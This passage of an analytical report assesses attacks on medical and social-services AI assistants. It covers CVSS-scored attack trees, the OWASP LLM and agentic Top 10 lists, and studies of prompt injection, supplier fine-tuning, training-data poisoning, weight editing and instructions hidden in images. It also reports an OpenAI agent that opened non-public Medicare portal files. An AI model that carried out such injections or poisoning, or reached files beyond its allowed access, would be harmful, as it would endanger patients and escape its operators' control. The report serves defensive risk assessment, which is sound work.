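| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | No 0.77; yes 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; basic account 0.62; administrator 0.27 |
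| User interaction (UI) | Must somebody else do something? | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |

The highest possible result is 3.89, for an easy attack over a network by someone who needs neither an account nor anyone's help.

Suppose a stranger emails the clinic a malicious letter that a worker must open. If the analyst counts email as a network attack, the score is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.8

Now suppose an employee with a basic account attacks the system and needs nobody's help:

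8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.8

The scores are equal because needing a basic account and needing another person's help carry the same weight, 0.62, but the two situations are otherwise very different. The stranger can be anywhere and can send a hundred letters with little effort, but each one fails unless somebody opens it. The employee belongs to a small group of identifiable people, may know exactly whose record he wants, and leaves traces under his own login. The two threats also need separate defences, since scanning attachments might stop only the letter and tighter access rights could stop only the employee. The formula also leaves out how many people have a motive, which matters in a clinic that treats local families, where an employee's former partner may be a patient.

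FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) warns that the base score, which combines exploitability with impact, measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability to estimate likelihood. They argue that the public databases of scored flaws are among the most comprehensive data in cyber security, and that any number would be vague without them. That is a fair reason to use the scores to compare how hard two attacks are, but the scores do not estimate how often anyone will attempt them.

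Even the letter's score of 2.8 is open to dispute. The *User Guide* says that analysts should normally rate a malicious document as local, however it reaches the victim, which lowers the score to 1.8. But if the assistant collects letters from an inbox without anyone opening them, an analyst could reasonably choose "network" and "no interaction", which gives the maximum score of 3.9.

Professional scorers disagree in much the same way. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 06/29/2022* (2022) lists a file-handling flaw that VulDB, a vulnerability database, had rated as a network attack needing no user interaction. NIST rated it as a local attack that requires interaction, which lowers the exploitability score from 3.9 to 1.8. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) includes a case in which HiddenLayer, an AI security company, decided that the attacker needed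 a basic account. NIST's analyst decided that no account was necessary, which raises the score from 2.1 to 2.8.

### Scoring a whole path

To score the assistant, which nobody has deployed, Nagaraja and Bahsi matched each step in their trees to a published flaw in other software and used that flaw's ratings. Where several flaws fitted, they took the highest exploitability, and where none did, they adapted the ratings of a similar one. To combine the steps, they gave each OR node the highest score below it, since the attacker will choose the easiest way in, and each AND node, sequential or not, the lowest, since the attacker must complete even the hardest step.

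Here are the five ways to gain control of the prompt, before and after the paper applies controls to all five at once.

| Way in | Before | Controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked user account | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short-lived session tokens | 0.71 |
| Hijacked device | 3.89 | Sessions tied to an approved device | 1.62 |
| Malicious authorised user | 2.84 | Access limited by role | 1.23 |
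| Stolen key | 2.07 | Keys with narrow permissions | 0.90 |
| Intercepted traffic | 2.22 | Stronger encryption with a fixed certificate | 1.62 |

Without any defences, the easiest way into the system and the prompt injection that follows each score 3.89. The path takes the lower of the two scores, so it also scores 3.89. The calculation adds impact only once, at the attacker's goal. The paper rates tampering with medical decisions as having a high effect on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability, which adds 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The total, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5 out of 10.

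Thirteen of the 15 branches score 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting web traffic (5.9), which falls under the first goal, and flooding the assistant with prompts (6.5), one of seven ways to disrupt access. Other paths under the first goal include hijacking a session between the user and the model, tampering with the model, and orchestration errors, in which an attacker inserts tasks or corrupts the orchestrator's shared memory. One of the three main routes to leaked records exploits a shared cache, which stores recent computations to make answers faster. If the software does not keep users' data separate, one patient may receive an answer meant for another.

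Nagaraja and Bahsi say this is because they chose to model attacks that are easy to launch over a network and to give each goal a high impact on exactly one of the three security properties. They argue that the trees still show where each path is weak and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing defences. They cite earlier work that found too little variation in CVSS scores for individual attacks on language models. They hoped that scoring whole paths would help, but before treatment it hardly does. Those scores would not help a hospital decide whether to deal with prompt injection or model tampering first.

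### Choosing defences

The scores vary more once the paper adds controls. It rates the effort each control requires from 1 (a small change that one engineer can make) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme or lasting burden on staff). These ratings are ranks, so two controls at level 2 do not necessarily take as much effort as one at level 4. For prompt injection, the paper compares four packages of controls.

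| Package | Path exploitability | Base score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up and separate the text sent to the model | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The first package helps little because an attacker who cannot take over a device can still hijack an account. The third package normalises unusual characters, separates the user's text from the instructions and adds rules against attempts to override them. It is a reasonable choice for a clinic that cannot change its login system. Protecting every entry point lowers the score most, and adding a human approver for high-impact actions does not lower it further. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend considering approval as a last safeguard.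 Alerts and audit logs can limit the damage from an attack, but they never change the score because they do not make any attack harder to carry out.

For orchestration errors, by contrast, restricting which tasks the orchestrator may run and checking their order and signatures lowers exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62. Protecting every entry point achieves the same score at a slightly higher minimum cost, and doing both does not reduce exploitability further.

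These results depend heavily on how the tree is structured. All five of its ways to reach the prompt involve a user's account, device, key or connection, but an attacker can send a forged referral letter without any of these, because the letter arrives through the normal channel and the assistant reads it. The paper's ranking of controls is reversed for this attack. Better logins and encryption, its best package of technical controls, would leave the letter's score at 3.89. Controls on text would reduce the score to 2.22, and human approval, which had seemed redundant, would reduce it to 1.62.

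Two of the scoring rules also deserve caution. The first rates the execution step as complex if at least half of the ways in are complex. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to count a tie as complex, but greater complexity lowers the score, so a tie makes the system look safer. If there are two ways in, a clinic could lower the execution score by making one harder, even though an attacker would use the other. This does not affect the best result for prompt injection, where the ways in already limit the path's score to 1.62.

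The other rule takes the lowest score in a sequence, so an attack with five difficult steps scores the same as an attack with one. It also differs from FIRST's guide, which allows analysts to score a chain of flaws by its least restrictive exploitability ratings. Under FIRST's method, cleaning up the text would leave prompt injection at 3.89, because reaching the prompt would be as easy as before. Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule is more sensible for planning defences, since an attacker has to complete every step, but their path scores are not comparable with chained scores from elsewhere.

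None of the three papers reports a live attack on the assistant or a test of any defence. The fall from 3.89 to 2.22 after cleaning up the text comes entirely from changing attack complexity from low to high, which multiplies the score by 0.44/0.77, or about 0.57. The score would fall by the same amount whether the filter stopped one malicious prompt in ten or nearly all of them. Both 2026 papers also reuse the architecture and threats of the 2025 paper, so their agreement that prompt injection is a leading danger is not independent confirmation. A clinic could still use the diagram, the boundaries and the trees as a starting point if it redrew them for its own software and included the letters it receives.

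## Lists set by expert vote and incident records

Exploitability scores compare how hard attacks are to carry out, but a clinic with little money for security also needs to know which attacks happen in practice. The best-known attempt at a ranking is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks. The third version, dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026), is the first to base its order partly on incident records.

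### How OWASP makes the list

Earlier versions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on hundreds of practitioners, who voted on which risks matter most. In the 2026 edition, the vote has 75% of the weight and incident data have 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*. The project's leaders chose this cautious split because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

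Steve Wilson, who founded the list, described the data to ReversingLabs, a security company. The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. Only 6,639 records had enough detail to classify, so the project excluded the other 1,075 (about 14%). If vague records are more common for some risks, excluding them will have shifted the ranking.

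"Incident" is also a loose term for some of these records. An entry in a vulnerability database normally describes a flaw found in a product, often by a researcher who reported it before anyone had exploited it, while an entry in a harm database describes something that happened to somebody. A total that includes both therefore counts product flaws together with actual harms.

OWASP's announcement of 2 September mentions thousands of real incidents, but neither it nor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the most detailed account of the method, names the databases. Both also omit how often the classifiers agreed with a human reader and the rule for combining votes with incidents. ReversingLabs adds only that a quarter of the weight can move an entry by one "tier" when votes and incidents differ widely, without giving the size of a tier.

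The published accounts of OWASP's list omit the rule for combining votes with incident records, which could determine which risk ranks first. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten by incidents, so a weighted average of its ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second on both counts would average 2 and finish ahead of it. Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly on both counts but finished second, behind prompt injection, so OWASP probably used a different method.

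### The ten entries

Invicti gives each risk's place in both editions. The examples below use the invented clinic assistant and children's services assistant.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A forged referral letter contains an instruction to the clinic assistant |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | One patient receives another's test result |
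| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The clinic assistant can cancel anyone's appointment, although it only needs to book for the patient who is asking |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The clinic installs a model that somebody tampered with before delivery |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody slips false examples into the data for further training |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One crafted message sets off hundreds of paid operations |
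| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A chart summary omits a penicillin allergy |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | A user gets the assistant to reveal its instructions and the tools it can call |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search of the file store returns another council's files |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | A draft letter holds an image link that sends case details to an outside server |

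The embeddings in the ninth entry are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Many retrieval systems use them to find passages with similar meanings.

Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, mainly because practitioners now worry more about cost. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can trigger dozens or hundreds of internal operations. Hamid and Brohi's suggested limit of 15 requests an hour would do little to control that cost, since a single request could use up the clinic's budget.

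Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. It rose to third place with support from both the vote and the data. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, is sceptical of the high ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own faults, and that restricting it would leave organisations less secure. His argument is about systems that maintain software, though, and a clinic would probably gain nothing from an assistant that can cancel other patients' appointments.

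Improper output handling fell five places while its scope grew. It now includes programs that automatically load links and images from a model's answer. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it became more urgent. The lower rank is no reason for a clinic to stop checking what external content its AI assistant's drafts load.

Some entries overlap. Changing a dose in the clinic's guidance pages, for example, could count as either data poisoning or a vector and embedding weakness because, according to SC Media, the second entry includes poisoned retrieval results.

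OWASP also arranges the ten entries in a diagram of three rings, which DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes. The outer ring holds the ways an attack can enter, which are prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring holds four weaknesses that make an attack worse, including excessive agency. The centre holds the effects, which are disclosure, overconsumption and misinformation. The forged referral letter involves all three rings because it enters by injection, exploits the assistant's freedom to send a confirmation, and causes the disclosure of an address. Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026) points out that OWASP draws the four middle entries with dashed lines because each can belong to more than one ring.

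### Is prompt injection rare because defences work?

Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect" and says it understates the risk, because security teams work so hard to block injection that few successful attacks reach a public database.

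This could be true, but a low count has several possible causes. The number of recorded cases is roughly

recorded cases = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share filed as prompt injection

If attackers made 10,000 attempts on well-defended systems and 1% succeeded, there would be 100 successful attacks. If staff noticed half of these and filed a tenth of the ones they noticed in a database as prompt injection, the database would contain five cases. It would also contain five if attackers made only 200 attempts on poorly defended systems and half succeeded, with the same rates of notice and filing. The first situation fits OWASP's explanation, and the second fits the view that attackers seldom try prompt injection.

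| Explanation for the low count | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Logs full of blocked attempts, and many more successes at similar services with weak defences |
| Few people try | Few attempts anywhere, even where defences are weak |
| Victims don't notice | Audits that find successful injections staff had missed |
| Records use other labels | Injections that turn up when somebody rereads cases filed as disclosure or as ordinary software flaws |

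Some evidence supports the last explanation. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 security advisories that mention language-model components and were published on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. The researchers sorted 100 of them by hand using OWASP's 2025 list. Most of the flaws fitted existing categories of coding error, and prompt injection and supply chain risks were underrepresented.

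*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines flaws in which a model's output or decision affects the rest of a program. Four conventional categories of injection and execution error, including SQL injection, account for 65.9% of these flaws. The paper argues that such categories do not fully capture the model's part in the attack. For example, if a planted instruction makes a model write a harmful database command, the official record may mention only the command. OWASP's classifiers could correct the category if the record describes the whole chain of events, but many records may be too brief to include it.

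OWASP's three rings suggest another way injections could be undercounted. If a classifier gives each record one label, it may file the forged letter by its effect, disclosure, rather than by how it got in, injection. Some of the cases that raised disclosure to second place may therefore have begun as injections. The published accounts also omit whether OWASP allowed more than one label per record.

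Some remarks by supporters of the list seem to conflict with the defence effect. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route. If attackers often used that route, the record should contain many such cases, because few defences would stop them. Their absence would suggest that few people are trying it yet, or that victims have not noticed.

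The larger problem is that OWASP's argument, as stated, can explain any result, since a high count would have shown that injection is dangerous and a low one is taken to show that teams are working hard against it. Security companies also have an interest in this reading because it treats a low number of attacks as evidence that their customers are spending money well. OWASP's announcement includes praise from executives of five such companies. The argument may still be right, but it needs to be tested in a way that could show it to be false.

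A group of clinics could set up two decoy copies of an assistant with invented patient records, one with the usual filters and one without, and log every attempted attack for six months. If both copies drew many attempts and far more succeeded on the unfiltered one, that would support the defence effect. If there were hardly any attempts on either, that would suggest the threat is overrated for services of this kind. The decoys would attract strangers who scan the internet for easy targets, but they would miss attacks aimed at a particular person, such as a man who writes to his former partner's real clinic to find her. To count those, the clinics would also need logs from live systems. Experiments on medical models can help estimate what share of attempts succeed.

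Until someone collects such data, it seems reasonable to keep prompt injection near the top of a clinic's list because of the harm it could do and because it has no complete fix. The incident record does not show that it is the most common problem.

### Why voters and incidents disagree about misinformation

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top by incident count. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. Misinformation finished seventh, up from ninth.

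OWASP's definition covers output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading, but credible enough to influence a person or another program. A case summary that omits the police call-out would count as incomplete, even though nobody attacked the system. In this respect OWASP's list is more useful to health and social services than NIST's taxonomy, which covers only attacks.

One likely reason for the gap is that security staff focus on attackers and may see wrong answers as someone else's responsibility. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Many voters may also be thinking of a chatbot whose user can ignore a bad answer. Invicti argues that this picture is outdated because other software now acts on model output.

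Misinformation's high count also has weaknesses. A wrong answer is easy to see and share as a screenshot, whereas an injection may leave no visible trace. A database of AI harms would include wrong answers, but most vulnerability databases don't record them. Misinformation's position therefore depends heavily on how many of the 7,714 records came from each source, and OWASP's announcement doesn't give that breakdown. A simple count also ignores severity, so an invented opening time carries the same weight as a wrong dose.

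Even so, seventh place is probably too low for this risk in the two invented systems. Any summary can omit something, while an injection requires someone with a reason to attempt it. A council that strictly followed OWASP's order would address excessive computing bills before false sentences in children's files.

### A separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 researchers and other specialists. The list comes from expert review and gives no fixed weight to incident data. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives goal hijacking and rogue agents as examples. In goal hijacking, an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do. A rogue agent departs from its intended behaviour and acts harmfully, and there may be no attacker involved at the time. Other entries cover misused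 tools, abused privileges, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents.

The project's leaders divide the lists by what the model can do. The list for LLM applications covers a model that is one component of a program. Once the model can call tools, keep a memory between sessions and set off further events, its risks belong on the agentic list. By this rule, the clinic assistant needs both lists because it books appointments, while the children's services assistant fits mostly within the first because it cannot file or send anything. The lists overlap somewhat, since excessive agency, which mainly concerns models that act, remains on the first list.

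### What MITRE ATLAS and NIST add

MITRE ATLAS and NIST's report AI 100-2 do not rank risks. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, organises ATLAS by tactics and techniques. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as stealing data, and a technique is a way of doing it. Techniques enter the catalogue when attackers have used them or researchers have demonstrated them realistically, and outsiders can submit case studies. ATLAS labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, a distinction that would also have been useful in OWASP's data. ATLAS suits the forged letter because an investigator can record the hidden instruction and the theft of the address as two steps of one attack.

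AI 100-2 is the *Adversarial Machine Learning* report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. It draws its entries from research papers, so it can include an attack long before any criminal uses it, but like most literature reviews it doesn't show how often attacks happen. The March 2025 edition replaced one from January 2024. MITRE releases numbered updates to ATLAS as new material comes in, so two organisations that both claim to use ATLAS may be using different versions with different categories.

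An OWASP appendix links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, citing a fixed version of each. Invicti's list of the nine includes ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not AI 100-2, NIST's attack taxonomy. A hospital that has organised its tests around AI 100-2 would have to work out for itself how they relate to OWASP's risks.

### Health and social services in the record

Neither OWASP's announcement nor the detailed accounts of the method break down the 6,639 records by sector, so the share from health or social services is unknown. It is probably small, but that would not mean these services have few incidents, because vulnerability databases list a flaw under the product that contains it. If a transcription tool leaked recordings, the leak would be listed under the tool, not the hospitals or councils that use it. A mistake in one clinic's own settings, such as a login that opens every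 patient's record, would usually have no entry.

Hospitals and councils tend to report incidents through channels other than vulnerability databases. A council that sends a mother's address to her violent former partner may have to tell the data protection regulator, and a hospital would report a wrong dose through its patient safety system. For a hospital or council, its own reports are likely to be a better guide than OWASP's sample, provided staff record whether a language model was involved.

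ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, publishes an annual list of health technology hazards. Misuse of AI chatbots ranks first on the 2026 list, according to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026). ECRI's main worry is that general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can give false, misleading or biased information in the tone of an expert. Many of these tools are unregulated, and nobody has validated the general versions for use in healthcare.

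ECRI has said that its own specialists chose the entries for earlier lists, drawing on incident investigations, reporting databases and the organisation's device tests. TechTarget's article gives no votes, counts or weights for the 2026 ranking. The ranking is therefore best read as the judgment of people who see many incidents rather than a measurement of how often chatbots cause harm.

ECRI's top hazard is similar to the one OWASP ranks seventh. Much of the difference in rank arises because OWASP addresses people who build applications and can be attacked through them, while ECRI ranks harms to patients, including those who ask a public chatbot about their symptoms at home. A hospital can't filter that conversation or limit the chatbot's permissions. ECRI's order is more relevant to what happens to patients, and it agrees better with OWASP's incident data than with OWASP's voters.

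### When the AI is the intruder

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a Medicare portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance scheme and pays its social security benefits. SBS News reported the case in September and The Straits Times in October, both after OWASP's August list, so it is almost certainly not among the 7,714 records.

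Most of the categories discussed so far assume that an AI system is the target. In this incident an AI agent was the intruder, and an agent can break into a portal that contains no language model. OWASP defines "sensitive information disclosure" as exposure by a system that contains a language model, so conventional categories fit better for the agency that held the files. Under STRIDE, the event is information disclosure, and also elevation of privilege if the agent got past a control that should have stopped it.

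For whoever was running the agent, the best match on OWASP's LLM list is excessive agency, because the agent could open files that it should have left alone. The agentic list has more exact labels, but the choice depends on the cause. Goal hijacking would fit if planted text had redirected the agent, tool misuse if it had used a permitted tool unsafely, and rogue agent if it had gone beyond its task without anyone's prompting. NIST's taxonomy would cover a person who bypassed the agent's restrictions to use it for a break-in, since that is misuse. It has no obvious place for an agent that nobody directed to the files, because every attack in the taxonomy involves an attacker with a goal.

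A useful record of such a case would need separate fields for the system that lost the data and the system that took it, each with its own category. With only one field, Services Australia might log a website fault while OpenAI might log an agent failure, and anyone comparing the records could miss that they described the same event.

The case also affects how a clinic or council lists its possible attackers. The attackers in the earlier examples, such as a father under a no-contact order or a criminal who sells personal data, all had a motive. An agent may open a confidential file for reasons unrelated to the people it describes, perhaps because the file looks useful for another task. Files that are safe only because no person would think to look for them are poorly protected against software that can try thousands of addresses.

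## Controlled tests of medical models

Prompt injection heads OWASP's list, but incident records can't show what share of attempts succeed. To measure that, researchers attack a model repeatedly under fixed conditions and calculate the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their stated aim. In tests on medical questions, this rate has often been above 80%. However, the researchers gave their attackers very different powers, from control of a patient's browser to control of the model itself, and they didn't all count success in the same way.

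### Dangerous advice from an altered message

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025, JAMA Network Open) reports the test that most closely resembles the invented clinic assistant. In each of its 12 scenarios, a patient describes a problem and asks for treatment, and an attacker wants the model to recommend something unsuitable. Examples include red ginseng for a cancer patient, the opioid oxycodone for a tension headache, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

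The main experiment used three small, cheap models. Each conversation had six turns. At turn 3, when the patient asked for treatment, software added hidden instructions to the patient's message before the model received it. In seven scenarios, the instructions used details of the patient's case to make the bad advice seem reasonable. In the five most dangerous scenarios, they cited invented research or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model gave an unsafe recommendation at turn 4.

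Lee and colleagues ran each of 12 scenarios three times on each of three models, for 108 attacked conversations. They also ran 108 controls without an injection. The 94.4% success rate in the study's summary therefore refers to 102 of the 108 attacked conversations. The models made unsafe recommendations in four of the controls.

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
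| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 (100%) | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 (100%) | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 (83.3%) | 14 of 36 (38.9%) |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

The bad advice persisted in more than two thirds of conversations when the patient asked about safety at turn 5. The attacker did not cause all of the bad advice. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 attacked conversations and 10 of 36 controls contained inappropriate advice at turn 6.

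The attack worked about equally well at every level of risk. It succeeded in all 27 moderate-risk conversations. The paper reports success in 42 of 45 high-risk conversations and 33 of 36 extremely high-risk ones, but it probably swapped these two results, because it lists four high-risk scenarios, enough for 36 conversations, and five extremely high-risk scenarios, enough for 45. The failures are consistent with a swap. Three were Claude 3 Haiku's refusals to recommend thalidomide (extremely high risk), and the other three were in requests for opioids for a cough (high risk). The correct success rates would then be 91.7% for high risk and 93.3% for extremely high risk. These similar rates don't show that the models' safeguards work equally well against every danger, because the researchers used invented evidence only in the most dangerous scenarios.

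In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, with the injection in the patient's first message. The injection succeeded in five of five attempts on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in none of the controls. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval is 48% to 100% for five successes out of five, and 28% to over 99% for four out of five. The results also can't show that Claude became less resistant between versions, because the researchers had refined the attack.

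### What the attacker already controlled

In the main experiment, the researchers used their own program to alter the patient's message. For the larger models, they simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, which could come from a compromised extension. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack trees, either attack would come after another step, such as taking over the patient's device. The 94.4% figure applies only once that step has succeeded.

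An attacker who controls the browser could probably also rewrite the model's answer on the screen, so a model that resisted injection better would give this patient little protection.

Lee and colleagues' result is more worrying for text that outsiders can send without breaking into a system, such as the forged referral letter. They argue that documents and health records could carry similar attacks without privileged access. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and instructions in one letter among many documents might influence a model less than those in the patient's own message.

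### When the supplier is the attacker

A clinic may buy an assistant that a company has built on someone else's model. The company writes instructions that patients and staff never see, and a dishonest company could use them to promote a product. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack, as well as one in which a supplier fine-tunes a model on harmful answers and then distributes the altered copy.

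The researchers had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised records from an American hospital. They used 1,000 notes for fine-tuning and 200 for testing. The attacks were meant to make the models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, recommend a dangerous combination of drugs and order unnecessary scans. The table gives the share of test notes for which a model made each recommendation.

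| Model and recommendation | No attack | Hidden instructions | Fine-tuning on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o: dangerous drugs | 1.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o: MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B: vaccine | 99.5% | 2.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3 70B: dangerous drugs | 3.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B: dangerous drugs | 2.5% | 11.4% | 74.1% |

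PMC-Llama, a specialised medical model, seems to resist hidden instructions well, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its poor ability to follow any instructions. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect limited capability rather than security. Newer models were not reliably safer. Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4.

Recommendations also varied widely between models without any attack. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient in the test, while Llama-2 70B recommended it for only 8%. Switching between these models could change a clinic's results almost as much as an attack could.

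A clinic would struggle to detect the tampering by giving the model a standard medical exam. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, GPT-4o scored 80.2% after fine-tuning on harmful drug advice and 80.8% after fine-tuning on clean answers. The gap was wider on PubMedQA, a test based on research papers, at 61.2% against 67.7%, but a clinic would normally have no clean copy for comparison.

Checking the answers with another model worked no better. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Random guessing would be right about half the time if the two kinds were equally common, so GPT-4 probably accepted nearly all the malicious answers as clean.

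Rewording the input lowered the attacks' average success rate against GPT-4o by about 33 percentage points for hidden instructions and 43 for harmful fine-tuning. But if the attacker had also fine-tuned GPT-4o on reworded prompts, the reduction was only about 10 points, and on Llama-3.3 70B there was none.

The effect of harmful fine-tuning grew with the share of harmful examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. The experiment fits a dishonest supplier better than a stranger who slips a few false records into a hospital's data, since the stranger would fall far short of that share.

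### False facts in the training data and the weights

An outsider may have a better chance of poisoning the original training data, which often comes from the open web. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues simulated this by planting false medical information in The Pile, a large public dataset for training language models. Even a small amount could produce a harmful model.

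Some medical subjects are more exposed to data poisoning than others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, and names of specific medicines are among the rarest. There are fewer true statements to offset a false claim about a rarely mentioned medicine, so it may take fewer planted pages to change what a model learns about it.

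The researchers also propose comparing a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which condition. This could catch a false claim about a medicine, but not one about a particular person, such as an invented police call-out in a family's file, because no medical database records what happened to that family.

An older experiment, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), changed the model directly instead of its training data. It inserted false medical facts by altering about 1.1% of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The method relied on earlier research suggesting that some layers of a language model work rather like a lookup table. For example, a phrase about insulin produces a list of numbers called the key, k. The layer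 multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W, to get a value, Wk, which makes the model likely to continue with "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar).

The attacker calculates a different value, v*, that would make the model continue with "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar) instead. The next step is to find new weights W* that turn the same key into the false value. In simplified form:

W* = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

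Multiplying both sides by k gives W*k = Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, so the layer now produces the false value. For an unrelated key q, where kᵀq = 0, the added term is zero and W*q = Wq, so the layer's output for that other fact doesn't change. Real keys overlap somewhat, so the full formula includes another term to account for this.

Han and colleagues tested the attack on models with six to eight billion parameters, using 1,025 biomedical facts. GPT-4o wrote the facts, and a doctor who checked 50 found 47 fully consistent with the intended false statement. After the attack, the models were much more likely to give the false completion, even when the researchers reworded the question, but they predicted ordinary text as well as before. In a further test based on medical licensing questions, the altered Llama-3 8B gave a different answer from the original in 36% of cases, although a different answer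 is not always wrong. Han and colleagues caution that larger models might respond differently.

The attacker in this experiment needs a copy of the weights and a way to get the altered version into a clinic. Han and colleagues suggest comparing a model's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its file, with that of the official version. This would reveal changes made after the official release, but not the kind of poisoning that Alber and colleagues simulated, because the false information would already be in the official version.

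### Instructions hidden in medical images

Prompt injection also works through medical images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core, all of which were susceptible. Text hidden in an image could make a model produce harmful output, and human observers did not readily notice the text. According to Healthcare in Europe, the images included CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and photographs, and some instructions were in very small or low-contrast print.

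The access an attacker needs depends on the kind of image. A CT scan usually goes from the scanner to the hospital's archive, so an attacker would need a way into one of those systems. But anyone who can send the clinic assistant a photograph of a rash could hide text in the image.

Prompt injection can also happen by accident. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "incidental prompt injection" for pen marks on real pathology slides that affect a model's reading. A filter that looks for malicious instructions might miss these marks because nobody wrote them to deceive a model.

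The newest models in these attack experiments are the three from 2025 that Lee and colleagues tested, so the rates may not apply to models released in 2026. But Yang and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that newer models resist attacks better.

### Errors without an attacker

Models also make mistakes when nobody interferes with them. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in clinical notes. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of a note-writing system, which differed in their prompts and workflow. The hallucination rate was 1.47%, or about 191 sentences containing something the model had made up, and the omission rate was 3.45%.

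A rate per sentence can make a note seem safer than it is. If a note has 20 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing an invention, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ = 0.26

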